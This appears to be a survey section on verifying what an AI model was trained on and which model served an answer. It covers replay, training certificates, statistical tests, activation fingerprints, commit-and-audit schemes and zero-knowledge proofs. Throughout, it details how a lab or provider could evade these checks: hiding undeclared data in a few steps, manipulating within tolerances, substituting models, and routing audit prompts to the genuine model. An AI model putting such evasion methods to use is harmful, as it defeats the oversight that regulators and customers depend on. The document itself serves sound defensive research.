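The main experiments used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (units of text), with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps. Average memorization of each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. Choi and colleagues saw the same pattern in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the exact data order. It was clearer at one billion parameters than at 70 million. The pattern was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

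One test based on this effect checks the order of the data. If the claimed order is false, each example from the segment has an even chance of a memorization change above the median for the whole training set. The chance that at least 70 of 100 sampled examples would then be above the median is about 1 in 25,000.

Another test estimates how much of the declared data the Prover skipped. The Verifier finds the value that separates the lowest 10% of memorization changes among validation examples from the rest. Few examples that the model trained on should fall below this value, but skipped examples behave like validation examples, so about 10% of them will. If 4% of a segment's examples fall below the line, the Prover can have skipped at most 40% of the segment. In general,

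λ = (share of the segment below the line) / (share of the validation set below the line) ≥ κ,

where κ is the fraction skipped. With simulated omissions of 5%, 50% and 95%, the test consistently separated honest segments from dishonest ones. A high λ doesn't prove that anything is missing, so the Verifier uses it to decide which segments to replay.

These tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute. The Verifier computes losses for four samples, each equal to 1% of the training data, and computing a loss takes about a third of the work of a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3. This excludes replay, which adds another 5.6% for each segment the Verifier replays when there are 18 segments of equal length.

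In the combined protocol, the Verifier recomputes the seed and runs the tests that need little compute on every segment. It then replays the segments that look suspicious, plus some chosen at random. For each replay, it divides the distance between the replayed and reported weights by the average distance the two runs moved during the segment. A result above the tolerance is strong evidence of forgery, though the Verifier may repeat the replay before concluding this.

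### Data that nobody declared

The tests did well against crude forgeries. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues spliced together two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint. The weights changed abruptly at the splice, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data from before it. A forger can hide the abrupt change by adding fake checkpoints whose weights lie on a straight line between the two runs, but those checkpoints failed the memorization test because they had not been produced by training.

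Undeclared data is harder to find, since the Verifier cannot measure the loss on examples it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added 5% of code from GitHub to a segment declared as web text, the memorization tests showed no difference. The weights did move further than in neighbouring segments, which would lead a Verifier to replay the segment, and replaying it exposed the addition. However, a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected. Choi and colleagues say that the protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it receives a particular input. It would probably also miss the few hundred safety-test questions that the Verifier of M worries about, because they are a tiny part of a training set with billions of tokens.

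The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores on its attempts. Most of the data doesn't exist until training is under way, so the developer can't hash it beforehand to fix the seed. This is a serious omission because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to turn a language model into a useful assistant or agent.

A Verifier also needs the Prover's data, weights and code, as well as hardware that can reproduce a segment. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. If the hardware is too expensive or specialised for the Verifier, the Prover could retrain a chosen segment on its own machines and save weights more often. The Verifier would then pick a smaller segment from the new record, and they would repeat the process until the segment is small enough for the Verifier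 to check itself.

### How much difference to allow

A Prover can exploit the tolerance, because replay accepts any manipulation small enough to fit inside it. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this room for manipulation for customers who pay a cloud provider to adapt an open model to their data. Before the job starts, someone replays a short stretch of honest training on several kinds of chip and records how far the gradients differ. Su and colleagues used ten GPU models from NVIDIA and AMD for this calibration. They turned the recorded differences into a profile with a limit at each percentile, such as the median and the 95th, and multiplied the limits by three for safety.

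During an audit, the Verifier replays a segment, computes one gradient at its own end point and another at the provider's, and compares the differences between them with the profile. A profile is more likely than a single overall distance to reveal a large change in a small part of the model. Su and colleagues prefer gradients to weights because some training operations, such as capping the size of updates, shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights.

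The system caught providers that skipped data, reused old gradients, calculated at lower precision or tampered with the data. It also withstood an attacker that knew the limits and stayed within them while trying to change selected answers. Every earlier method in the comparison, including Proof-of-Learning, failed against this attacker in at least one setting. In the main tests on honest training, the system raised false alarms on fewer than 0.5% of segments. The highest rate overall was 1.1%, when Su and colleagues reused a profile on a different dataset.

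The whole system added 14.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting calibration. It can work from states saved every 2,000 steps, which takes almost 2,000 times less storage than saving every step. These results are encouraging, but the system's own designers built the attacks used to test it. The largest model tested was Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters, and most of the tests on it trained only about 25 million of them. The design needs an honest majority on the committee that does the replays, and it does not cover attacks on the optimizer state, the running averages that many training programs keep alongside the weights.

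Nguyen and colleagues built a replay system for scientists who check each other's models. The scientist who trains the model submits statistics about the gradient at every step. When a forger copied these statistics from genuine training, replay caught the forgery, but none of the detectors the researchers tried could distinguish it from honest work. This is a reason for caution about statistical tests that take little compute. The memorization tests are less vulnerable to this problem because the Verifier calculates them from the saved weights instead of relying on figures from the Prover.

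To save storage, the scientist publishes a Merkle root of the saved weights after each epoch, learns which segments the verifier has drawn, and deletes the rest. If the total number of draws is fixed, a scientist who has seen the last one knows that the remaining epochs won't be checked and can be faked. The tests covered only models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, and verification required 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources of training the model again, mostly because the verifier trains a reference model for comparison.

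### A certificate written during training

In the methods so far, the Verifier does the replay. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move it to the developer's side. A recording program runs alongside the training, replays randomly chosen steps as it runs, and writes the results into a signed certificate. They call the certificate a witness, but it is unrelated to the witnesses that countersign transparency logs. The Verifier checks the certificate against the initial and final weights without repeating any training.

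The certificate is a hash chain. Its first record contains a single-use number, a hash of the starting state and a hash of the update program, which is the code that carries out one training step. A second record identifies the recording program and the code around it. After that comes one record per step, each signed with a new key that the recorder uses once, so that someone who steals a later key can't forge earlier records. For every step, the recorder does the following:

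1. Before the step, it records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data.
2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
3. It hashes these fingerprints together with the previous record to get a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most 0.01 (the setting in the main tests), the step is due for replay.
4. If so, it runs the update program again on the original inputs and compares the results.

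The trainer can't cheat only on steps that will escape replay, because the draw that selects steps for replay depends on fingerprints the trainer has already recorded. It could still train repeatedly until a draw happened to miss every false step, so the Verifier allows one attempt per single-use number and treats an abandoned run as a failure. Liu and Sharma also seal the update program and limit its size, because a trainer could otherwise hide a dataset inside the program without declaring it as data.

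Hashing billions of weights in full at every step would be slow, so the recorder multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the product. For example, if a row of the weight matrix is (1, 2) and the narrower matrix has a single column, (0.6, 0.8), the product is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Changing only one of the weights always changes the product, but changing both can leave it the same, as with (5, −1). If the narrower matrix has l columns, a change that leaves the products intact has to alter at least l + 1 weights in some row. Having to alter more weights makes tampering more likely to be caught by a second check, in which the recorder compares one randomly chosen weight during each replay.

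But the improvement can be tiny. Suppose a model has 2.02 billion weights in rows of 2,048, with 21 projections per row. The smallest change that can escape the projections affects 22 weights. If the recorder replays 1% of the steps and compares one weight each time, the guaranteed chance of catching that change in a given step is 0.01 × 22 / 2.02 billion, or about one in ten billion. The formal guarantee is almost worthless against an attacker who designs changes to evade the projection, so the case for the method depends on experiments. In tests with 100 million parameters, Liu and Sharma tried to alter a model's behaviour while leaving its fingerprint intact. The fingerprint still revealed every altered model they reported. In other tests, the changes that escaped detection had hardly any effect on the model's output.

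The method is much better at detecting ordinary training on undeclared data, which changes weights throughout the model and affects the optimizer state, so replaying any such step should reveal it. By the spot-check formula, a trainer who uses undeclared data in 300 steps has a 95% chance of being caught when the recorder replays 1% of steps. Liu and Sharma's detection rates closely matched the theory, and detection was almost certain at the levels that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But they spread the attacks evenly over the run. A trainer who fits the undeclared data into ten steps has only a 10% chance of being caught, so a Verifier concerned about small additions would need to require more frequent replays.

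For the largest model tested, with 2.02 billion parameters split across two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Verification ran on a single processor core, and the Verifier could check the certificate as it arrived without storing all of it.

### Asking what was in the data

The certificate lets a Verifier search the training data without seeing it. For every run of L tokens in a batch, the recorder stores

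h = d₁aᴸ⁻¹ + d₂aᴸ⁻² + … + d_L (mod p),

where d₁ to d_L are the tokens as numbers, a is a fixed base and p is a large prime. This is a rolling hash, which is quick to update as the window moves along the text. The Verifier hashes a passage in the same way and looks for it in the certificate.

A membership query is used to check whether the trainer used a passage, and a match shows that it did. To check that a passage was excluded, the Verifier has to search the records of every training step and confirm that they form an unbroken chain from the starting weights to the final ones. Exclusion can be proved only if the records are complete, and completeness can rarely be checked. It can be checked for training because, if the laboratory left a step out of the certificate, the fingerprint at the end of one record would differ from the fingerprint at the start of the next.

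The Verifier of M could search for the safety test questions with an exclusion query. According to Liu and Sharma, the certificate supports this even if the laboratory publishes only M's weights, but the laboratory must also publish the training data to answer both kinds of query. The search would miss a paraphrased or translated question because its hashes would be different. Anyone who has the certificate and a text can also find out whether the laboratory trained on that text, which may reveal more than the laboratory wants.

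All of this depends on the recording program, which runs on the trainer's machine and holds the signing keys. For their proofs, Liu and Sharma assume a secure way to show that the recording program ran correctly, such as a cryptographic proof of its execution. The practical version uses white-box cryptography, which hides keys inside deliberately obscure code. They assume that the trainer can't extract, modify or imitate this code. If that assumption is wrong, the trainer can sign a certificate for a training run that never happened.

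The evidence for the assumption is thin. Liu and Sharma asked an AI agent running on the model Kimi K3 to forge a valid certificate, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge this was not a full security audit and describe the protection of the surrounding Python code as "best-effort". A company whose flagship model depended on a false certificate could fund a much longer attempt. Keeping the keys in a chip instead of in software would make an attack harder, if the chip itself is trustworthy.

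### Choosing between the methods

Liu and Sharma discuss two other approaches. Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) use the traces that the order of training data leaves in a finished model. These traces can show that a model learned from certain data, but they can't rule out that it learned from other data as well. Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia (2026) check randomly chosen training steps using full saved states. This gives more direct evidence, but it was much slower than the projection method when Liu and Sharma compared the two on a model with 100 million parameters.

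| Method | Cost to the developer | Cost to the Verifier | Largest scale tested | What it catches | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Learning, Jia and colleagues | Storing saved weights | Replaying the largest changes in each epoch | ResNet-50, an image classifier | False steps in the replayed segments, though later papers forged logs that pass | The Verifier, who sees the log and the data |
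| Proof-of-Training-Data, Choi and colleagues | Storing saved weights and fixing the seed | 1.3% of training compute, plus replay | 124 million parameters for the attacks, 1 billion for the memorization effect | Spliced runs, invented checkpoints, skipped data and larger additions | The Verifier, who sees data, weights and code |
| OVIG, Su and colleagues | Storing states at intervals and paying a deposit | Replay by a committee; 14.3% extra computing for the system as a whole | A 4-billion-parameter model, trained in part | Skipped data, lower precision, tampering and targeted manipulation | Most of the committee, and an honest calibration |
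| SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues | Storing one epoch of saved weights, plus the drawn segments | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining | 500,000 parameters | Fabricated segments, false labels and altered gradients | The verifying scientist |
| Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory | Checking the certificate on one processor core | 2.02 billion parameters | Undeclared, missing and swapped data, if spread over enough steps | The recording program on the developer's machine |

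A regulator with its own computing cluster and legal access to the laboratory's data could use replay without trusting any software on the laboratory's machines. A customer has neither, so a certificate is more realistic, but the customer would have to trust a program that the laboratory could easily attack. Zero-knowledge proofs of training would remove the need for the cluster, the data access and the trusted program, but they would require far more computing. Nobody in this group has tested a method on a full training run close to the size of those for today's leading models, where replaying even one segment could occupy thousands of chips.

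A training transcript covers only the run it describes, so detecting a secret second run requires other evidence, such as the weight snapshots that chips would log under Shavit's proposal.

Reinforcement learning may be easier to verify with a certificate than with Proof-of-Training-Data, because the certificate's recorder hashes each batch as it arrives and doesn't need the data in advance. This is untested, since Liu and Sharma tested only language-model pretraining. Even if it worked, the certificate would prove only that the laboratory updated M using a given set of attempts and scores. Proving that M made those attempts and that the scoring followed the declared rules would also require a record of the environment in which M was working.

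## How can an outsider check which model gave an answer?

Even a perfect record of M's training doesn't show whether M produced the answers that customers receive. The provider runs the servers, and customers see only text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the substitutes a provider might use: a smaller model from the same family, a quantized copy, a fine-tuned variant, or a model from another family. The usual motive is to save money, but a provider may also reroute requests to a less busy model when demand is high, without telling customers.

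*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. (An API is the interface programs use to send requests to a model.) On both a mathematics and a science test, the answers one service sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed statistically from those of the official models. Mistakes can also change a model's answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some matched the reference version's use of tools only 61–72% of the time by a coarse measure. It also mentions a bug that degraded Anthropic's service for weeks before the company found it.

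A regulator would worry more about a laboratory that submits M for the safety test on 1 March and serves a different model in September. How well an outsider can detect this depends on whether they have only the text of the answers, the weights as well, or a commitment the laboratory made while generating the answers.

### Why the same model gives different answers

An outsider can run M again on the same prompt and compare the answers, but this often fails even when the provider is honest, because computers round their results and the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order still matters. A summary on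 OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. When two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines that ran one prompt through the model Qwen-3-235B 1,000 times. The model always took the highest-scoring token, so there was no deliberate randomness, but it still produced 80 different answers.

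In a September 2025 post, quoted by Willison (2025), Thinking Machines argued that identical requests can get different answers mainly because the load on the server varies. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the chip groups its sums. The answer one customer gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had instead blamed the chips' parallel threads, which finish in an unpredictable order.

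Thinking Machines published replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and used them to run a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, deterministically under vLLM, a popular serving program. The overhead is uncertain, but Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a vendor's blog post, puts it at about 34% for full determinism.

A Verifier can rerun an answer once and require an exact match if the routines are deterministic, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that this works only if both sides use the same model, software and type of chip. Providers often run several types of chip and their own software, so most methods have to tolerate differences that arise even when the provider is honest.

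### Comparing samples of text

A Verifier who can't reproduce a single answer can compare many. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, treats the question as a statistical one: do answers from the API and answers from the genuine model come from the same distribution? One of its tests calculates

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are answers from the genuine model, y and y′ are answers from the API, E is an average, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two genuine answers of 50 tokens agree at 12 positions on average, and so do two API answers, but a genuine answer and an API answer agree at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, it would be close to zero.

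To judge whether 6 is large, the Verifier mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two new sets and repeats the calculation many times. If fewer than 5% of these shuffles give 6 or more, the Verifier concludes that the models differ. The provider doesn't have to cooperate, and the Verifier doesn't need the weights if it can get genuine samples from a trusted service. Gao and colleagues released a dataset of a million answers from five models for developing such tests.

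Cai and colleagues tried the test against a provider that serves a copy quantized to 8 bits. For smaller models, the test detected the substitution at most 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the copy. It did better on larger models such as Llama-3-70B. But when the provider used the copy for only a fifth of its answers, the detection rate fell to about 5%, which is also the rate at which the test is designed to flag honest providers by mistake. The actual rate of false positives can be higher, because even a reputable provider's software can produce answers quite different from the reference.

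Other checks on text also did poorly at detecting quantized copies. A classifier that recognises a model's style had previously told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models of one family with about 80%. When telling a model from its quantized copy, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Llama-3-70B and its 8-bit copy also scored almost the same on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions (78.2% and 77.8%). Asking the model its name is even less useful, because the provider can put a false name in the model's instructions.

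Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues rated these as the strongest evidence available from software, since small changes to the weights affect them. But the Verifier needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison, and providers can withhold the log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for the top 20 tokens, while Anthropic's returned none. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably expose a determined provider, and saw more promise in hardware attestation.

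*API-TAIL* (2026) aims to make text tests fairer to honest providers by allowing for a range of legitimate ways to run the advertised model. It requires the test to flag each honest service in its evaluation at most 10% of the time, and this must hold in at least 16 of 20 repetitions with fresh calibration samples. A false-alarm rate near 10% would be acceptable for deciding whom to investigate but much too high for imposing a penalty.

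Customers of closed models have less to compare. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) assumes customers can't control the prompts or see the provider's logs, and uses only the summaries of a model's reasoning that come with its answers.

### Replaying an answer with a tolerance

A Verifier that has the weights can test individual answers much more closely. It feeds the prompt and the finished answer into its own copy of the model. Because the tokens are already known, the model can process them in parallel, often with three to five times the throughput of generating the answer. The Verifier then compares its results with the provider's and accepts small differences.

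*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to an answer. The provider records the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer and encodes them compactly. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for storing the layer's output directly. Ong and colleagues reported perfect accuracy in their own tests, but Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantization.

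TOPLOC has been used in reinforcement learning, where the training certificates of the previous section could not show that the right model had made the recorded attempts. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with the help of untrusted computers around the world. Each computer sends TOPLOC records along with the model's attempts, and validators can use the records to check the attempts up to 100 times faster than the computer produced them. Validators can also check a random sample. They reward valid batches and penalise invalid ones.

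Karvonen and colleagues propose a smaller fingerprint called Activation-DiFR. The provider multiplies the activations by a random matrix that both sides can generate, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving distances. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit copies from two tokens of output. In the hardest comparison, where the provider and the Verifier used different chips, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to match the accuracy TOPLOC reached with 32.

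Neither kind of fingerprint shows that the model wrote the text. A provider could produce an answer by other means, run the genuine model over it and send the resulting activations. A laboratory could use this method to blame M for an email that one of its employees wrote. It wouldn't help a provider save money, because the provider would still have to run the genuine model.

Token-DiFR, the other method in the paper, checks how the provider chose each token. Models usually choose with some randomness, which vLLM creates by adding noise to the logits:

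zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature (which controls how much randomness there is) and gᵢ is random noise. The token with the highest z wins. The noise comes from a seed, so a Verifier who knows the seed can recreate it exactly. The test score is the z of the token the Verifier would have chosen minus the z of the token the provider returned.

For example, suppose the Verifier calculates 5.30 for "big", 5.29 for "large" and 2.30 for "huge". If the provider returned "large", the gap from "big" is 0.01, which rounding easily explains. If the provider returned "huge", the gap is 3.00, which would be suspicious. The Verifier averages the gaps over many tokens because one token is rarely enough to tell which model gave the answer.

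Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using about a million tokens for each of nine configurations per model. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. They scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, considering only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 at detecting 4-bit copies within 300 tokens. Storing the model's working memory of earlier tokens at 8 bits is a subtler change, and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

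Fixing the seed also blocks an easy way to cheat. A provider can adjust the temperature of a quantized model until the average probability of its tokens looks normal. After this adjustment, a simpler test based on those probabilities performed close to chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

The hardest model to check was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its parts. When the researchers accepted several types of chip as honest, the basic score could not detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, but combining the scores differently could. One legitimate program for running the model differed from vLLM about as much as the 8-bit memory did, and the researchers left it out of the main honest group. A contract that promises "the same model" would therefore need to state which differences the customer accepts.

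Token-DiFR adds no work for the provider, but the verifier needs the weights, the sampling code and the seed. A laboratory could use it to check its own servers, but customers of a closed model can't. Customers of an open model can do without the seed by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from sampling. But a dishonest provider could notice that setting and use the genuine model only for those requests.

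### Committing first and opening later

In commit-and-audit methods, the provider commits to a record of its computation as it answers. Once the provider can no longer change that record, the verifier chooses which parts to inspect. VeriLLM (2025), a protocol for networks of untrusted computers, combines such commitments with replay. VeriLLM reports that verification takes about 1% of the computation needed to produce the answers, assuming that at least one verifier is honest.

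*CommitLLM* (Carrone, Kingston, Puebla and Toscano, 2026) avoids most of the replay. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which developed it with the software company LambdaClass, describes it as a prototype for open models. With each answer, the provider returns a short receipt that commits the provider to the computation, the prompt, the sampling randomness and the server's settings. If the Verifier challenges an answer, the provider opens the tokens and layers the Verifier asks for.

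Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying activations by large tables of weights. The Verifier checks these multiplications with a shortcut known as Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose part of the model has the weights

W = [1 2; 3 4],

where the semicolon separates the rows, and the activations going in are x = (5, 6). The correct result is y = (1×5 + 2×6, 3×5 + 4×6) = (17, 39). In advance, the Verifier picks secret numbers r = (2, 1) and combines the rows of W in those proportions, which gives v = (2×1 + 1×3, 2×2 + 1×4) = (5, 8). To check the provider's answer, it only needs two short sums:

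v·x = 5×5 + 8×6 = 73 and r·y = 2×17 + 1×39 = 73.

If the provider claims (17, 40), the second sum is 74 and the Verifier rejects the claim. A provider who knew r could claim (16, 41), which also gives 73, so the Verifier has to choose r at random from a large range and keep it secret.

The measured models store weights and activations as 8-bit integers, and the order of addition doesn't change an integer sum, so these checks can be exact. But attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, uses rounded arithmetic, so the Verifier replays that computation and allows a tolerance. In tests with more than 1,000 tokens of text, over 99.8% of the values were off by at most one step on the 8-bit scale, but the largest error was 8 steps for a Qwen model and 9 for a Llama model. A provider might be able to hide some manipulation within that tolerance.

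Recording the data slows generation by about 12–14%, not counting the work of completing the commitment, which LambdaClass measures separately. For Llama-3.1-70B, a routine audit of ten layers takes the Verifier about 1.3 milliseconds per token on an ordinary processor, and a full audit of one token takes about 10 milliseconds. The Verifier needs the public weights to prepare its secret numbers, but not to check each answer. The provider has to keep the underlying data for as long as a challenge is possible, so a customer who becomes suspicious three months after an answer may be too late to check it.

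*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) uses the same order of events with full cryptographic proofs, which are much slower to produce. The provider commits to the activations at the boundaries between sections of the computation, then proves only some of the sections. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving seven of 47 sections took 22% of the time needed to prove them all. But if only one section is false, a random selection of seven will include it at most about 15% of the time.

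### One random path through the network

A cheaper protocol replaces these proofs with a check on a tiny part of the computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, treat a model as layers of nodes, each of which computes its activation from those in the layer before:

aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ).

Here aⱼ is the activation of node j, the aᵢ are the activations of the nodes that feed into it, wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is a fixed function. The protocol works as follows:

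1. Before deployment, someone publishes a Merkle root of the model's weights.
2. The provider runs the model on the customer's prompt and sends the answer with a Merkle root of all the activations.
3. The Verifier sends a random number, which picks one output node, then one of the nodes that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
4. The provider opens the activations and weights needed to recompute each node on this path, with their Merkle proofs.
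5. The Verifier checks the proofs and recomputes each node. It accepts the answer only if all of them are correct.

Suppose a tiny model has inputs 1 and 2, two middle nodes and one output. With the published weights, the first middle node is 0.5×1 + 0.25×2 = 1.0 and the second is 1×1 − 0.25×2 = 0.5. The output is 2×1.0 + 4×0.5 = 4. (In this example, φ leaves positive numbers unchanged.) A provider who wants the output to be 5.6 can claim that the second middle node is 0.9. The output node then passes the check, since 2×1.0 + 4×0.9 = 5.6. The Verifier next checks one of the two middle nodes at random, and catches the lie only if it picks the second.

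Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking one random node anywhere in the network. This worked badly because related models have similar activations in the early layers and differ mainly in the later ones. A path always includes the later layers, and it connects the output to the input, which the provider can't change.

The protocol is much faster than zkLLM, a system that proves the whole computation in zero knowledge. For Llama-2-7B, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations, while zkLLM took 388.3 seconds on the same machine. Verification took 12.44 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. The protocol's proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes, partly because it includes weights. The verifier doesn't need its own copy of the model, but the provider has to reveal some weights and activations, which a laboratory with a secret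 model may refuse to do.

The method gains this speed by weakening soundness, the assurance that a false claim will rarely pass. The paper's formal result applies only when a provider runs a different model and honestly commits to that model's activations. The substitute's answers must also differ substantially from the genuine model's, so the result may not cover a good quantized copy.

The experiments support this limited claim. One version of ResNet-18, an image classifier, had learned to tell dogs from cats, and another to tell dogs from squirrels. The researchers tested 176,100 random paths on pictures of dogs and found a difference on every one. They also compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base model on 25 passages of text. The differences were measurable throughout, though they were small in the early layers and grew towards the output.

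A provider who can invent activations is much harder to stop. If the provider changes one node in a layer of N nodes, checking one random path detects the change with probability 1/N. The example above had N = 2, so the chance was one half. Llama-2-7B has layers with 4,096 nodes, which reduces the chance to about 0.02%. By the spot-check formula, a 95% chance of detection would require checking more than 12,000 paths.

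Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge activations. In one attack, they used the method used to train models to search for activations that would produce the desired output. None of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing. Those attempts used prompts of at most ten tokens, and stronger attacks may exist. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that full soundness for language models remains an open problem. The protocol is better suited to repeated audits of a provider who would lose a lot if caught once.

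| Method | Models tested | Detection and errors | Cost | Does the Verifier need the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Equality Testing*, as tested by Cai and colleagues | Llama-3-70B and others | About 5% detection when a fifth of answers come from an 8-bit copy | Many samples; no work for the provider | No, if it has trusted samples |
| TOPLOC, Ong and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, among others | No errors in its own tests; disputed for quantized copies | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus replay | Yes |
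| Token-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues | Three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters | Near-perfect for 4-bit copies after 300 tokens, at 1% false alarms | Replay; no work for the provider | Yes, and the seed |
| CommitLLM, LambdaClass | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and 70B | Exact for the large multiplications, approximate for attention | 12–14% slower generation, plus completing the commitment | Yes, to prepare the checks |
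| Random path, Anchuri and colleagues | ResNet-18 and Llama-2-7B | Caught every substitute tested; 1/N for one altered node | 5.8 ms to commit and a 3.4 MB proof | No, only their Merkle root |

### Is it still the model that passed the test?

A laboratory that switches models after a safety test can try to hide the switch by looking for signs of an audit. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises benchmark questions and sends them to the genuine model, but sends other requests to a cheaper one. The provider passes every check on those questions because the genuine model answered them.

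The Verifier can make cheating harder by concealing which requests are audits until the provider has committed. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model and returns a commitment to the logits with every answer. The auditor poses as a customer until it receives the answer, then identifies itself and demands a proof. The paper estimates that the provider has to store about one kilobyte per token. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) also requires the provider to commit before it sees the Verifier's test question, but the commitment is to features that a separate tool extracts from the activations. This added 18.5% to the provider's work for single requests, but at most 2.1% when the server processed 32 at a time.

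These precautions fail if the auditor's prompts don't resemble those of real customers. The safest approach is to audit a random sample of actual traffic, although that may expose customers' conversations to the Verifier. If the laboratory sends 5% of its traffic to a substitute model, the spot-check formula gives 60 audits a 95% chance of catching it, assuming an audit never misses a substituted answer. If audits miss half of the substituted answers, the same chance requires about 120 audits.

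The audits must also be linked to the model that was tested. Anchuri and colleagues assume that the published Merkle root of the weights is correct, but a laboratory could test M and publish the root of another model. The tester can guard against this by auditing the test answers on 1 March against the root that the laboratory will use in September. The record of the test should include M's instructions and settings, because the same weights can behave differently with a different system prompt.

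## What can be proven without revealing the model?

Most of the checks in the last section require a copy of the weights or a look at some of them, which a laboratory with a secret model won't provide. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so the laboratory could use one to prove a claim about M to a regulator, a customer or a foreign government without showing them any weights. The obstacle is the amount of computing needed to produce the proof.

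### One statement and three properties

The basic statement is "the weights behind this commitment give this output on this input". The commitment, the input and the output are public, and only the Prover knows the weights. Luck and colleagues list three properties that a proof system for audits needs:

- Completeness means that the Verifier always accepts if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of records.)
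- Knowledge soundness means that if the Verifier accepts, the Prover really has weights that fit both the commitment and the output, except with a tiny probability.
- Zero knowledge means that the exchange tells the Verifier nothing beyond the fact that the statement is true.

For M, the laboratory would publish a commitment to the weights on 1 March and attach a proof to each answer in September. A customer could then confirm that the tested weights produced the answer, but not that the answer is correct or harmless.

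### How a long computation gets a short proof

Checking a proof should take much less work than repeating the computation. Many systems achieve this with the sumcheck protocol, a technique from the early 1990s. It lets the Verifier check a very large sum, such as the sum of products of weights and activations in a language model, without adding up the terms itself.

The function g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy has the values 1, 1, 3 and 6 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The Prover claims that these values add up to 11.

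1. The Prover adds up the function for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open, which gives 2 + 7x. The Verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 11.
2. The Verifier picks a random value, x = 4, which makes 2 + 7x equal to 30. The Prover puts x = 4 into the original function and sends 9 + 12y. The Verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1, gets 9 and 21, and confirms that they add up to 30.
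3. The Verifier picks another random value, y = 5, which makes 9 + 12y equal to 69. It then calculates g(4, 5) itself and also gets 69.

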